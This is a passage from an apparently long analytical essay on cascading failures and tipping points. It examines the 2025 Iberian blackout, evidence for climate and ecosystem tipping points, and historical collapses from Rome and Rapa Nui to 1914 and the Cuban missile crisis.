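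| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops carrying power to France |

The grid separated from France's 24 seconds after the first large disconnection. Automatic systems began to cut off customers, which is the standard defence when a grid suddenly loses supply. This couldn't stop the collapse and, as in the stock market, the usual safeguard made the problem worse, because cutting off customers raised the voltage. Customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, and lines that carry less power push the voltage up.

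The official measures gave little cause for alarm. *Final Report on the Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2026) notes that the voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 per cent above its nominal value for just 16 seconds, short of the 30 seconds required for a violation on the European incident scale. None of the earlier swings counted as a violation either.

Power came back much more slowly than it had gone out. Most power stations need electricity to start, so a grid that has lost power stays down after the voltage problem has passed, which is a form of hysteresis. The Spanish grid operator got its first substation working at 12:43 with electricity from France, and Morocco also supplied power (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Meanwhile, engineers made "black starts", in which a power station starts without outside electricity and then feeds a small area around it. The trade journal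 Power Peak Digest reports that eight of these areas were running in Spain by 15:30, although some first attempts failed.

Portugal had to begin restoring power with black starts at two power stations. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reports that supply from Spain arrived at 18:36 and that Portugal's whole transmission network was working by about midnight. All of Spain's substations had power by 4:00, and 99.95 per cent of demand was being met by 7:00. Restoring power reversed the grid failure but not all of its consequences. The encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* lists at least seven deaths in Spain, including three members of one family who died of carbon monoxide poisoning, probably from a faulty generator.

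### Why both cascades were reversible

In the market, the five-second pause gave people and programs time to stop reacting to each other. Nobody managed to pause the Spanish cascade. Albustami and Taha cite the expert panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. The cascade ended when the peninsula separated from the rest of Europe and went dark, which left the grid across the border working.

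The second advantage was France's working grid, which could supply electricity because the blackout had affected only a small area of the country, and only briefly. The market could also draw on outside buyers who had money and a fairly good idea of what the companies were worth. Some Accenture shares sold for a penny, but the company had the same staff and customers at 2:50 as at 2:40.

Both systems also remained physically intact. The relays spread the blackout by disconnecting machines before high voltage could damage them, so the power stations were available again that afternoon. Engineers had restoration plans and knew how to carry them out. The exchanges had records of every trade and the authority to cancel the worst ones.

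If a cascade reached every country, no unaffected neighbour could help with the recovery, as France did after the Iberian blackout. Outside help is not strictly necessary, since the black starts in Portugal worked without it, but those stations had been prepared for the job and their staff had to manage alone for only six hours. After a global failure, the factories that make spare parts might also have stopped, and fuel and food would run down while people tried to restart them. World trade also has no central exchange that could pause it briefly and cancel the last half hour's transactions, as can happen in financial markets.

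Restoration spreads from part to part much as failure does. One working power station can start another, and each live substation can supply the next. Recovery can grow from a few survivors if each restored part brings back more than one other before it breaks down again, but it dies out and has to be restarted if that number is below one. Iberian engineers could keep trying if an attempt failed, because they still had the connection to France. Without outside help, the number of attempts would depend on how long the fuel, equipment and skilled people lasted.

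This argument rests on two local cases and no global one, and there are reasons to think people would recover from most global cascades. A failure would probably hit some regions less than others, and the survivors would still have much of the world's knowledge and equipment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites a 2020 analysis by Rodriguez, which concluded that a collapse with no later recovery is possible but extremely unlikely. The two local recoveries can't confirm that estimate, because both depended on an outside world that was still working.

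### Cascades between parts of the climate

Some climate scientists have proposed that cascades could happen on a planetary scale, where nothing outside the system could restart it. For example, meltwater from Greenland could weaken the AMOC, which might then reduce rainfall over the Amazon. Fang and colleagues describe a model by Wunderling and colleagues (2021) that links the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the AMOC and the Amazon rainforest. Each of the four follows the standard equation for a tipping point, with global warming as the driver, and affects the others once it has tipped.

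If the push is 0.2, on the scale where the threshold is 0.385, a part that would tip at 4°C of warming by itself would tip at about 1.9°C. Wunderling and colleagues ran the model many times with different values for the thresholds and links. The links tended to make the whole system less stable, and the ice sheets often tipped first. In a later version of the model, temporarily exceeding the final temperature increased the risk of tipping by up to 72 per cent.

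These results come from a model that represents each ice sheet as a single number. Fang and colleagues say that the thresholds and link strengths rest largely on expert judgment, and that methods for estimating them from data hardly exist yet. Some links would also work against a cascade. For instance, an AMOC collapse would probably reduce global warming somewhat.

The distant past offers some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Around 34 million years ago, the climate cooled in two steps, which some researchers explain as a change in the AMOC followed by the growth of the Antarctic ice sheet. Fang and colleagues use this as an example of two parts tipping in sequence because the driver kept changing until it reached the second threshold, not because the first directly caused the second.

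## Do ecosystems and the climate have tipping points?

Researchers who model climate cascades assume that Greenland, the Amazon and the other parts of the climate system they include each have a tipping point. A sudden drop on a graph can't confirm that a tipping point exists, because a sudden cause or a long natural cycle could produce the same drop. For years, ecologists cited abrupt changes in the northern Pacific as examples of an ecosystem switching states. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005) note in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* that longer records pointed to a slow, regular cycle instead.

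Convincing proof needs three things:

- Two stable states under the same conditions. A lake at a given phosphorus level can be either clear or murky, and stays as it is.
- A jump. As the driver changes slowly, the system moves from one state to the other within a narrow range of the driver.
- Hysteresis. When the driver goes back, the system returns at a different value from the one at which it left.

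These tests suit systems that tip when the driver reaches a critical level. A system that tips because the driver changes too quickly, or because of random fluctuations, might fail some of them.

"Stable" also needs a definition, since a murky lake may look stable when it is only slow to clear. Schröder and colleagues count a state as stable only if it lasts until every individual present at the start has been replaced. This may take days for microbes but takes centuries for a forest, so nobody has run the experiment on a forest.

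### What controlled experiments found

Researchers can test for two stable states in several ways. They can raise the driver and lower it again, or disturb the system strongly and see whether it recovers. They can also start several tanks with different mixtures of species under the same conditions and see whether they end up alike. Schröder and colleagues found 35 such experiments and discarded 14, mostly because they were too short. Of the remaining 21, 13 showed two stable states and eight showed only one.

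Ten of the 12 laboratory experiments found two states, but only three of the nine field experiments did, and none of the marine ones. Constant laboratory conditions may preserve a fragile second state that bad weather would destroy outdoors. Researchers may also choose laboratory species they already expect to switch states.

The laboratory experiment in *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (Faassen, Veraart and colleagues, 2015) comes closest to passing all three tests. It used light as the driver for a population of cyanobacteria, the microbes that often turn lakes green. Too much light damages these cells, but a dense population shades itself and can survive light that would kill a sparse one. If some cells die, the rest get more light and more of them die, which is an amplifying feedback.

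Faassen and colleagues found two stable states with hysteresis between them, so the population recovered late when conditions improved. They wrote that earlier work had shown hysteresis unambiguously only in cells and their metabolism, never in a population or an ecosystem. The 13 positive results in the older review don't necessarily contradict this, because an experiment can find two states without reversing the driver.

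The jump was the part of the result that fit the theory least well. The cells adapted to strong light during the experiment, so they departed from the predicted path and avoided extinction. The population also responded slowly, which can hide its true state. A lake with hundreds of species probably has more ways to depart from the standard model than a single species in a laboratory.

Lake Veluwe's late recovery comes fairly close to demonstrating a tipping point in the field, but the lake took years to turn murky, and bream fishing changed conditions while it recovered. The lake may also be unusual, since Davidson and colleagues found no sign of two alternative states in temperate lakes.

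### Thresholds in 4,601 field results

Individual cases can't show how common thresholds are. In 2020 the ecologist Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues investigated this using 24 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They split some of these by environmental pressure or type of response, making 36 in total. Together these contained 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as fertiliser, warming, fishing and changes in land use, all from field experiments or outdoor observations.

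Each effect is a comparison between a disturbed place and an undisturbed one. If a fertilised meadow grows 150 grams of plants and an unfertilised one grows 100, the effect is a 1.5-fold increase. Hillebrand and colleagues then checked how the effects changed as the pressure rose.

In 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, the effects changed with the strength of the pressure, but this would happen with or without thresholds. The spread of the results is more informative. If ecosystems have thresholds at different levels, the results should spread out as pressure rises, because some ecosystems will have crossed theirs and others will not. The spread changed significantly in eight meta-analyses, but in two it shrank, and in three it grew only under the most extreme pressure. The remaining three gave statistical evidence of a threshold: the effects of land use on mammal numbers, of warming on corals,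 and of fertiliser on the respiration of soil microbes.

Two stable states should also make the results fall into two clusters with few in between. None of the 36 meta-analyses showed this.

Hillebrand and colleagues also put all the pressures on a common scale and pooled the data. The spread then increased only in the top 3.5 per cent of the range. They called this a "sledgehammer effect", since a strong enough pressure will transform almost any ecosystem. Even under the weakest pressures, some ecosystem measures changed more than fivefold.

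The tests may have missed thresholds that were there. To check this, Hillebrand and colleagues simulated data for nine situations, five with thresholds and four without, and added increasing amounts of random noise. Without noise, the tests found the thresholds in nearly every case. With moderate noise, the test for two clusters failed completely, and the test for spread soon weakened unless every ecosystem had the same threshold. Julian Merder, who worked on the study, said in a University of Oldenburg press release that even moderate noise made the thresholds undetectable. The researchers are more optimistic in the paper's methods section, where they write that two of their three tests stayed reliable until the noise was about half as large as the effect. But one of those two also responds to gradual change.

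A negative result from a weak test should barely change anyone's mind. Suppose noise reduces the chance of detecting a real threshold to 10 per cent, and the test gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when there is no threshold. A negative result then has a probability of 90 per cent if there is a threshold and 95 per cent if there isn't. Someone who initially put the probability of a threshold at 50 per cent would lower it to about 49 per cent.

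The study is evidence that most ecosystems don't tip at about the same level of pressure, because its tests would have detected a shared threshold even in fairly noisy data. It cannot rule out that each ecosystem has its own threshold, as in the region whose patches of vegetation tipped one by one. It also provides no evidence about hysteresis, because it compared places under different levels of pressure instead of following one place as the pressure rose and fell.

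Steven Lade and colleagues made a similar objection in the same journal in 2021. They argued that good evidence of thresholds in particular ecosystems still stands even if those thresholds don't show up in pooled data. In a published reply, Hillebrand and his co-authors (2021) agreed that such evidence is extensive and restated the study's main conclusion that thresholds are hard to detect, which does not mean they don't exist. But they doubted that a list of positive cases could show how common thresholds are. A researcher who watches a lake for ten years and finds nothing unusual may have less to publish than one who finds a threshold.

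The review by Schröder and colleagues offers a rough check on this because it includes experiments that tested for two stable states and did not find them. Six of the nine usable field experiments were negative, and the true share of negative results would be higher if others went unpublished. Nine experiments are too few for a reliable estimate, but they give little support to the idea that most ecosystems have two stable states.

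Both sides accept that thresholds exist and that people usually cannot locate them in advance. They disagree mainly about policy. Lade and colleagues think that knowing about a possible threshold makes people more careful. Hillebrand and colleagues reply that limits tend to become targets, as when governments set fishing quotas at the top of the range that scientists recommend. They also worry that people who watch for thresholds will overlook slow damage.

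### Abrupt shifts in climate models

Nobody can experiment on the whole climate, so much of the evidence comes from models. Simple models, like the five-box model of the Atlantic, represent a few quantities and feedbacks. Detailed models divide the atmosphere and ocean into a grid and calculate how heat, water and air move between the cells.

Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, note that researchers have often made the AMOC tip in simple models but rarely in detailed ones. Scientists usually build a simple model to study one amplifying feedback, so they leave out many processes that might oppose it. Detailed models can also show partial change. Water might stop sinking in one part of the North Atlantic but continue sinking in another, whereas a simple model can only switch the whole circulation on or off.

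A simple model doesn't have to tip, though. When Rietkerk and colleagues added fresh water to a simple AMOC model, the circulation jumped to another state if the salt feedback was strong, but declined smoothly and reversibly if it was weak. Researchers have to find the feedback's real strength outside the model.

The latest large survey of detailed models is Angevaare and Drijfhout's *Catalogue of strong nonlinear surprises in ocean, sea-ice, and atmospheric variables* (2026). They used an algorithm to search simulations from 54 models under five emissions paths for large changes covering at least a million square kilometres. To count as abrupt, a change usually had to include a jump of at least 4.5 times the region's normal variation within ten years. They also counted slower changes that were too large for the warming alone to explain, such as the near-total loss of sea ice from a large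 part of the Arctic.

Of the 73 cases found, only 15 were abrupt. No single type of change appeared in a majority of the models. A large area of the Arctic lost most of its year-round sea ice in 22 models, and the AMOC almost stopped in nine. Sea ice loss was abrupt in seven models in the Arctic and in four around Antarctica.

These counts are not probabilities, partly because many simulations ended in 2100, before a slow collapse could finish. In one of them, the AMOC had fallen from about 18 million to 7 million cubic metres per second, and Angevaare and Drijfhout think it would almost certainly have collapsed if the run had continued. Chance also affects the outcome, as the split between the GISS runs showed.

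A similar survey of the previous generation of models, published in 2015, found 37 cases. The increase may partly reflect a better search method and more simulations that run past 2100. But some changes also occur at lower temperatures than in the older models. Arctic winter ice collapsed at 4.5 to 8.2°C of warming in the older models, and mostly at 2.5 to 4.1°C in the newer ones. In two models, the AMOC collapsed even under a low-emissions path that meets the Paris Agreement's targets.

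One of these two models hints at a real tipping point. Its AMOC fell to about 3 million cubic metres per second under low, middle and high emissions, only somewhat more slowly when emissions were lower. Because the same collapse happened on very different emissions paths, the circulation's own feedbacks probably caused much of it.

The survey also adds to the evidence for cascades, which had come almost entirely from simple models. In nine simulations, the deep winter mixing of the northern Atlantic collapsed about 20 to 30 years before the AMOC did. Angevaare and Drijfhout conclude that the loss of mixing triggered the AMOC's collapse. However, this cascade occurred within one ocean, while simple models suggest a chain from ice sheets to rainforests.

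### Testing whether the shifts reverse

Angevaare and Drijfhout call their cases "strong nonlinear surprises" because the simulations cannot show whether the climate crossed a tipping point or whether the change could be reversed. Their search mainly tests for a jump or a very large change. It also checks whether most abrupt changes leave two clusters of values in the data, but one cluster can form before a change and another after it even if the two states are not both possible at the same temperature.

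Some abrupt shifts are reversible. Rietkerk and colleagues note that Arctic sea ice can disappear quickly in a model and return when the climate cools, without hysteresis. A survey that counted every abrupt shift as a tipping point would therefore count too many.

The newer Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project (TIPMIP) tests for hysteresis directly by warming climate models to a chosen level, holding them there and then cooling them again. CMIP (2026), the international programme that coordinates climate model comparisons, reports that in these experiments so far, some regions respond gradually, while others shift abruptly and often fail to return when the warming is reversed. Most of the experiments still use coarse-grid models.

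Detailed models might also be too stable. Rietkerk and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical about the evidence for climate tipping points, accept that this could be true in some regions. The models in the 2026 survey leave out the extra meltwater from Greenland's shrinking ice sheet, which would weaken the AMOC. Angevaare and Drijfhout also cite a 2026 study that gave more weight to models that match observations well. It projected a decline in the AMOC by 2100 about 70 per cent larger than the models' ordinary average.

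Other model errors produce shifts that may not happen in the real climate. In four models, the belt of heavy tropical rain over the Pacific rearranges itself, but those models begin with an unrealistic second belt. Many models also seem too sensitive to the removal of air pollution, which could exaggerate the weakening of the AMOC. No simple correction would turn the number of models that show a shift into a real-world probability.

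### Have coral reefs passed a tipping point?

In October 2025, the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, edited by Timothy Lenton of the University of Exeter and others, named warm-water coral reefs as the first part of the Earth system to reach its tipping point. The headline of Science Media Centre Spain's coverage, *Warm-water coral reefs pass their point of no return* (2025), was stronger than what the coral researchers had written. In *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (2025), McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, who wrote the chapter, answer yes when asked whether reefs have crossed the tipping point, but add, "We're not saying everything is now lost."

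They put the tipping point for warm-water coral reefs at 1.2°C of global warming, within a range of 1 to 1.5°C. Long-term warming had reached about 1.35°C when they wrote, and 2024 alone was above 1.5°C. Their main evidence from the reefs is the bleaching event of 2023 to 2025. Bleaching happens when overheated corals expel the algae that feed them. Corals can recover if the heat soon passes, but otherwise they may starve. During the event, more than 80 per cent of the world's warm-water reefs were exposed to enough heat to cause bleaching, but that figure doesn't show how many corals died.

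Warming had already passed 1.2°C when the previous report came out in 2023, but that report made no such announcement. McField and colleagues explain that they had not expected warming to get so close to 1.5°C so soon, and that they had less evidence of severe bleaching at the time. Both are good reasons for greater alarm, but neither is an observation of reefs switching to a second stable state at 1.2°C.

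The climate scientist Pep Canadell, who commented on the report for Science Media Centre Spain, set aside "the controversy over what is and is not a tipping point" and agreed that the damage is growing and accelerating. The coral researchers seem to share Kopp and colleagues' worry that people may give up, since they call for more conservation work and funding.

Whether mass coral death from repeated heatwaves is a tipping point depends on how much the reef recovers between them. A reef that lost half of its coral in each heatwave, and whose surviving coral grew by 10 per cent a year, would need a little over seven years to recover. If heatwaves came every eight years, the reef would recover each time. If they came every six years, it would have 11 per cent less coral at the start of each heatwave than at the start of the previous one. After six heatwaves, or 36 years, about half of the original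 coral would be left, and the decline would continue.

This reef has a threshold at about seven years between heatwaves, but it has no second stable state. If heatwaves became less frequent, the remaining coral would grow back. The coral dies in sudden steps because the heatwaves are sudden. Repeated heat can therefore destroy a reef without a tipping point.

A tipping point would also need something that could keep a reef dead in water cool enough for a healthy one, such as seaweed that covers the dead coral and prevents young corals from settling. This may well happen on some reefs. But the evidence McField and colleagues give in the Q&A is about heat, and by 2005 no marine experiment had conclusively found two stable states.

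Hillebrand and colleagues' field data are also ambiguous. Warming of corals was one of the three cases with evidence of a threshold, but the results did not form two clusters. No one has been able to test hysteresis on a global scale because the planet has not cooled. McField and colleagues say that reefs need warming to return below 1.2°C and eventually to about 1°C. Those temperatures are within the range they give for the tipping point, so even a full recovery there would not clearly show hysteresis.

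The three tests do not measure how serious the damage is. Reefs that take centuries to regrow are lost to the people who now depend on them for food and storm protection. Many reefs may be past a threshold for long-term survival, but the evidence does not show that they are past a tipping point, in the sense of a switch driven by the reef's own feedbacks.

### Where the evidence is strong and where it is weak

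| System | Two states under the same conditions | Jump | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanobacteria in the laboratory | Yes | Yes, but blurred by adaptation | Yes |
| Lake Veluwe | Probably | Slow, over several years | Yes |
| AMOC | In simple models, rarely in detailed ones | Near-shutdown in 9 of 54 detailed models, usually over more than a century | In simple models, rarely in detailed ones |
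| Arctic sea ice | Little evidence | Abrupt loss in 7 of 54 detailed models | No, the ice returns in models |
| Warm-water coral reefs | Little evidence | Sudden deaths during heatwaves | Unknown |

Tipping points are well established in some small systems where researchers can control the driver, and Lake Veluwe is a good, though imperfect, outdoor example. They are plausible for the AMOC, the large ice sheets and the Amazon, which have known feedbacks that could be strong enough to cause tipping. In the Amazon, fewer trees return less moisture to the air, which reduces the rain that the remaining trees need. But the evidence gets weaker as systems get larger, partly because nobody can reverse the driver on a whole ocean or rainforest to see what happens.

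For most ecosystems under growing pressure, the field data fit gradual damage better than a shared threshold, with large differences from place to place. Arctic summer sea ice also seems to decline gradually. Complexity and amplifying feedbacks are therefore not enough to show that an unfamiliar system has a tipping point. Anyone who claims it has one should be able to name the feedback, explain why opposing processes won't stop it, and describe the second state in which the system would then remain.

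## Does history show sudden collapse or slow decline?

Researchers can't test a past society for hysteresis, as they did with cyanobacteria, by raising a stress until it breaks and then lowering the stress to see where it recovers. Each historical case happened only once, with many causes changing at the same time. Researchers can still ask how quickly a society fell, whether the fall reinforced itself, and who was left to rebuild. Writers on global catastrophe often cite the same four cases, and the best-known account of each differs from what the evidence now supports.

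### The western Roman Empire

In 476 the general Odoacer deposed the last Roman emperor in Italy and did not appoint another. The empire had left Britain more than sixty years earlier, and the Vandals had held Carthage, the main city of its rich African provinces, since 439. The eastern half, ruled from Constantinople, lasted almost another thousand years.

Since the 1970s, Peter Brown and other historians have described the centuries around Rome's fall as a long transformation. Germanic kings kept Roman laws and officials, people went on speaking Latin, and the Church grew. Bryan Ward-Perkins replied in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that ordinary people lost a great deal, in some places quickly. Under the empire even peasants had good pottery, tiled roofs and low-value coins, and these became rare or vanished. Chicago Boyz, a group blog that sides with Ward-Perkins,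 says that the invasion across the Rhine in 406 set off "a fatal seventy year crisis".

Times Higher Education's *The end of the world as they knew it* describes the argument over when and how Rome fell as still unsettled. One reason is that the two camps measure different things. Brown's kind of history relies heavily on texts, which tell us most about bishops, kings and landowners. Few texts survive from the ancient world at all, which is why, as ACOUP's *Rome* (2022) explains, nearly every ancient historian now has to be able to read an excavation report. Ward-Perkins's archaeological evidence also gives different answers for different regions:

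| Region | What happened to everyday goods |
|---|---|
| Britain | Mass-produced pottery and new coins all but disappeared within a few decades of about 400 |
| Italy | Production and trade shrank over roughly two centuries |
| North Africa | Potteries went on exporting under the Vandal kings and for long afterwards |
| Eastern Mediterranean | The economy grew into the sixth century, and around the Aegean it fell sharply after about 600 |

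Skeletons from Thessaloniki, in the eastern half of the empire, show how much the choice of indicator matters. *Urban survival, population dynamics and historical transitions in Thessaloniki (316 BC-AD 1500)* estimates that a 20-year-old could expect another 24.4 years of life before Roman rule, 21.9 under it, and 20.3 in the early Byzantine period. By this measure, life expectancy fell more with the arrival of Roman rule than with the transition to the early Byzantine period. The largest drop, to 12.7 years, came after the Byzantine period. These figures leave out everyone who died before age ten, because young children's bones survive badly.

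Population would be the most useful indicator for studying catastrophe, but it is one of the hardest to measure. A review of Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2019) notes that few scholars deny that the Roman population fell, though direct evidence for the whole empire is hard to find. Harper blames plague and climate more than war and migration.

Whether a decline looks sudden also depends on the timescale. Historians propose that the city of Rome shrank from roughly 500,000 people to 50,000 over about 150 years. That is a loss of 90 per cent, but it averages only 1.5 per cent a year. The decline was uneven, since armies sacked or besieged Rome several times, but in the quiet years between sieges a resident might have noticed little more than some empty houses.

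The western Roman empire probably had an amplifying feedback. Each lost province stopped paying tax, which left less money for soldiers and made the next province harder to hold. The empire also had a working neighbour that could help it recover, as France helped Spain after the 2025 blackout. In the 530s the eastern emperor Justinian sent armies to retake Africa and Italy. They won, but the western state did not come back. The long war in Italy wrecked much of what had survived there, so outside military help can evidently make a collapse worse.

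Britain's experience is the most worrying part of Rome's fall for thinking about global catastrophe. Ward-Perkins argues that Britain's economy fell below its pre-Roman level because people who had bought their pots from specialists no longer knew how to make good ones. Modern societies depend on specialists far more than Roman Britain did. But Britain did recover over the following centuries, during which it had a great deal of contact with places that had kept the skills it lost.

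### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, seems a better model for the whole planet because its people had nowhere else to go. The nearest inhabited island is more than 1,900 kilometres away. According to the "ecocide" theory, which Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) made famous, about 15,000 islanders cut down their forest, ran out of food, and turned to war and cannibalism. The theory holds that the population crashed in the 1600s and that the islanders stopped carving their great statues.

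European visitors in the 1700s estimated that 1,500 to 3,000 people lived on Easter Island. If there had once been 15,000, only 10 to 20 per cent were left. But the evidence for 15,000 is weak, because a population of a few thousand would also be expected if a small group of settlers had grown slowly since about 1250 and never crashed.

A population crash would leave traces in DNA, because the descendants of a few survivors share more of it. Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024), in *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, looked for these traces in the remains of 15 islanders who lived after the supposed collapse but were very likely born before the disasters of the 1860s. They simulated many possible histories and compared the resulting genomes with the real ones. The histories that fitted best had no crash in the 1600s, and the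 team could reject those in which only 10 to 50 per cent of the population survived. A loss of less than half would have been harder to detect.

Archaological evidence supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* uses the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of population size. It compares four models of population growth, some of which let forest cover or climate affect the population. There are too few dates to tell which model is right, but none of the fitted models includes a collapse before Europeans arrived.

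The people of Rapa Nui did destroy the island's forest, probably helped by rats that had come with the settlers, and the genomes provide no evidence about this ecological damage. An ecosystem can therefore change drastically without its human population collapsing. Anyone who predicts that a climate or ecological tipping point will bring down a society has to show the link between the two, which seems to have been weak on Rapa Nui.

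The island did suffer a collapse later. In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders kidnapped a third of the population. Smallpox followed, and the number of islanders fell to about 110, under 4 per cent of the 3,000 who may have lived there in the previous century. This collapse was worse than anything in the ecocide story, and its causes came from outside the island. Rapa Nui is now a poor warning about a society exhausting its own planet, but a better one about a small, isolated population meeting something much more powerful than itself.

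### July 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. By 4 August, five of Europe's great powers were at war. Many people learn this as a chain reaction in which alliances pulled in one country after another, like Granovetter's rioters. A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969) added the role of railways. Armies needed days or weeks to assemble by train, so a government that waited while its neighbour mobilised risked losing the war before its own army was ready.

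The treaties themselves support the chain-reaction account less well than one might expect:

| Possible link | Did a treaty require war? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Russia helps Serbia | No | Russia mobilised |
| Germany helps Austria-Hungary | Only if Russia attacked | Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, five days before Austria-Hungary did |
| Italy helps Germany and Austria-Hungary | Only if others attacked them | Italy stayed neutral, then joined the other side in 1915 |
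| Britain helps France | No | Britain entered after Germany invaded Belgium, whose neutrality it had guaranteed in 1839 |

The alliances still mattered, because they shaped what each government expected and planned for. France had promised to fight if Germany attacked Russia, and Germany's only war plan assumed that France would. But several of the steps that spread the war depended on decisions that no treaty dictated, and Italy did not join its allies, Germany and Austria-Hungary.

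Leaders also changed their minds during the crisis. Tsar Nicholas II ordered general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and ordered it again the next day under pressure from his ministers and generals. On 1 August Wilhelm, who briefly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, wanted to send the whole German army east against Russia. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him it was impossible. The only plan the staff had ready sent most of the army west through Belgium. Nicholas still had a real choice, but Wilhelm had largely lost his years earlier, when his generals settled on a single plan.

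Historians disagree about who was to blame for the First World War. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that German leaders had wanted a war of expansion, while Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among leaders in several countries. Both describe people who made choices, and I know of no serious modern account in which treaties alone caused the war.

Much the same alliances that fought in 1914 had come through confrontations over Morocco and the Balkans between 1905 and 1913 without a general war, so alliances alone were not enough to cause one. Like small failures in a network, those crises are weak evidence that the system was safe. Governments may even have come to expect, as a result, that the other side would back down.

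The shrinking time to think did behave like a cascade. Austria-Hungary took almost four weeks to send Serbia an ultimatum, then gave it 48 hours to reply. Germany gave Russia and Belgium 12 hours each. The case suggests that people can lose control of a crisis even when every step is still a decision, if each decision leaves the next person less time.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 US aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island while his armed forces prepared to invade it. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised to take the missiles home, and most people thought the danger had passed.

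The Americans did not know that the Soviet force also had 98 tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for use in battle. The National Security Archive (2013), a research group at George Washington University, lists 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for short-range Luna rockets and six bombs. US intelligence did not detect any nuclear warheads in Cuba during the crisis. Planners assumed that the large missiles had warheads, but discounted tactical ones even after a plane photographed Luna launchers on 25 October. Analysts also mistook the cruise missiles, which could have destroyed the US base at Guantánamo Bay, for non-nuclear coastal defence weapons.

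Soviet officers were physically able to fire them, but it is less certain that they would have. A draft order would have let them do so if the United States attacked and they could not reach Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the operation, said the minister had given the permission orally. On 27 October Moscow banned any use without its orders. The Archive takes the ban as a sign that commanders had expected to use the weapons, and thinks they very probably would have done so against a landing. But the ban might also have held them back.

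An American invasion would therefore have had a threshold that its planners could not see. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary at the time, learned of the weapons only at a conference in Havana in 1992.

A second danger was at sea, where four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried one nuclear torpedo. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) found that US forces were unaware of this threat. According to National Security Archive (2022), one of the submarines, B-59, had run down its batteries and had to surface among American ships on the night of 27 October. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead with searchlights and fired more than 300 shells around it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, apparently thought that war had begun, ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo.

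Savitsky could not get down the narrow stairway quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were in the way. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and Savitsky's order never reached the torpedo crew.

This version comes mainly from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. None of the men who reported the order had been on the tower. Arkhipov was there, but in his only known public account, from 1997, he avoids the question of the torpedo and describes the launch only as something that could have happened. The broad outline seems sound, but the exact words and the sequence of events are uncertain.

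The danger on land also lasted longer than anyone outside the Soviet and Cuban leaderships realised. When the crisis appeared to end on 28 October, all 98 tactical weapons were still in Cuba, and the Soviet leadership planned to leave them there. On 8 November the Soviet envoy, Anastas Mikoyan, proposed training Cubans to take over the remaining Soviet weapons. He changed his mind after Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to shoot at low-flying American planes and told his UN representative that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. The ship carrying the warheads left on 1 December.

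No one in 1962 had all of this information. Leaders in Moscow knew about the warheads but not about the scene on B-59, and those in Washington knew where the submarine was but not what it carried. Neither government could have located the threshold just by paying closer attention. But both leaders understood that there was one, and backed away early. The case is therefore evidence that people can avoid a threshold they cannot see, although in this case they also relied on the luck of a blocked stairway.

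### Do states become more fragile with age?

Four famous cases can't show how states usually end. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Marten Scheffer, Luke Kemp and colleagues, studied a much larger sample with survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. According to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), the sample consisted of 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, in a database called MOROS, and 291 political units from a second database, Seshat.

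In both, the risk that a state would end rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. By contrast, as *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) points out, a person's risk of death doubles about every six or seven years after infancy and keeps climbing. The levelling off means that states have no fixed "shelf life". If the risk settled at 0.5 per cent a year, for example, a state that had lasted 200 years could expect to last another 200 on average.

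The result could mean young states are resilient and gradually lose that advantage, perhaps through growing inequality or damage to their land. It could also come from missing records. Wand (2024) points out in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis* that a state which lasted ten years may have left nothing for archaeologists to find. Researchers may also class such a state as a revolt, and Seshat, which mostly samples once a century, can miss it.

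A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every state has the same 0.5 per cent risk of ending each year, whatever its age, and a state of lifespan t has a 1 − e^(−t/100) chance of entering the database. A state that lasted 20 years then has an 18 per cent chance of being included, and one that lasted 300 years has a 95 per cent chance. A researcher who analysed only the recorded states would see the yearly risk rise from 0.12 per cent at age 20 to 0.36 per cent at 100 and 0.45 per cent at 200, then level off just below 0.5. Scheffer and colleagues found this pattern, but in the example it arises only because short-lived states are less likely to be recorded.

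Wand fitted a model of this kind to the real data. It fitted MOROS essentially as well as the ageing model did, and Seshat slightly worse. He presents this as a caution, not a refutation. Other studies have mixed results. An earlier analysis of 42 empires found no effect of age. *Cliophysics*, a study of modern African governments, found that in some countries the risk starts high, falls, and then rises again. This fits Wand's suspicion, because records of recent governments include the short-lived ones, but a change of government is a much smaller event than the end of a state.

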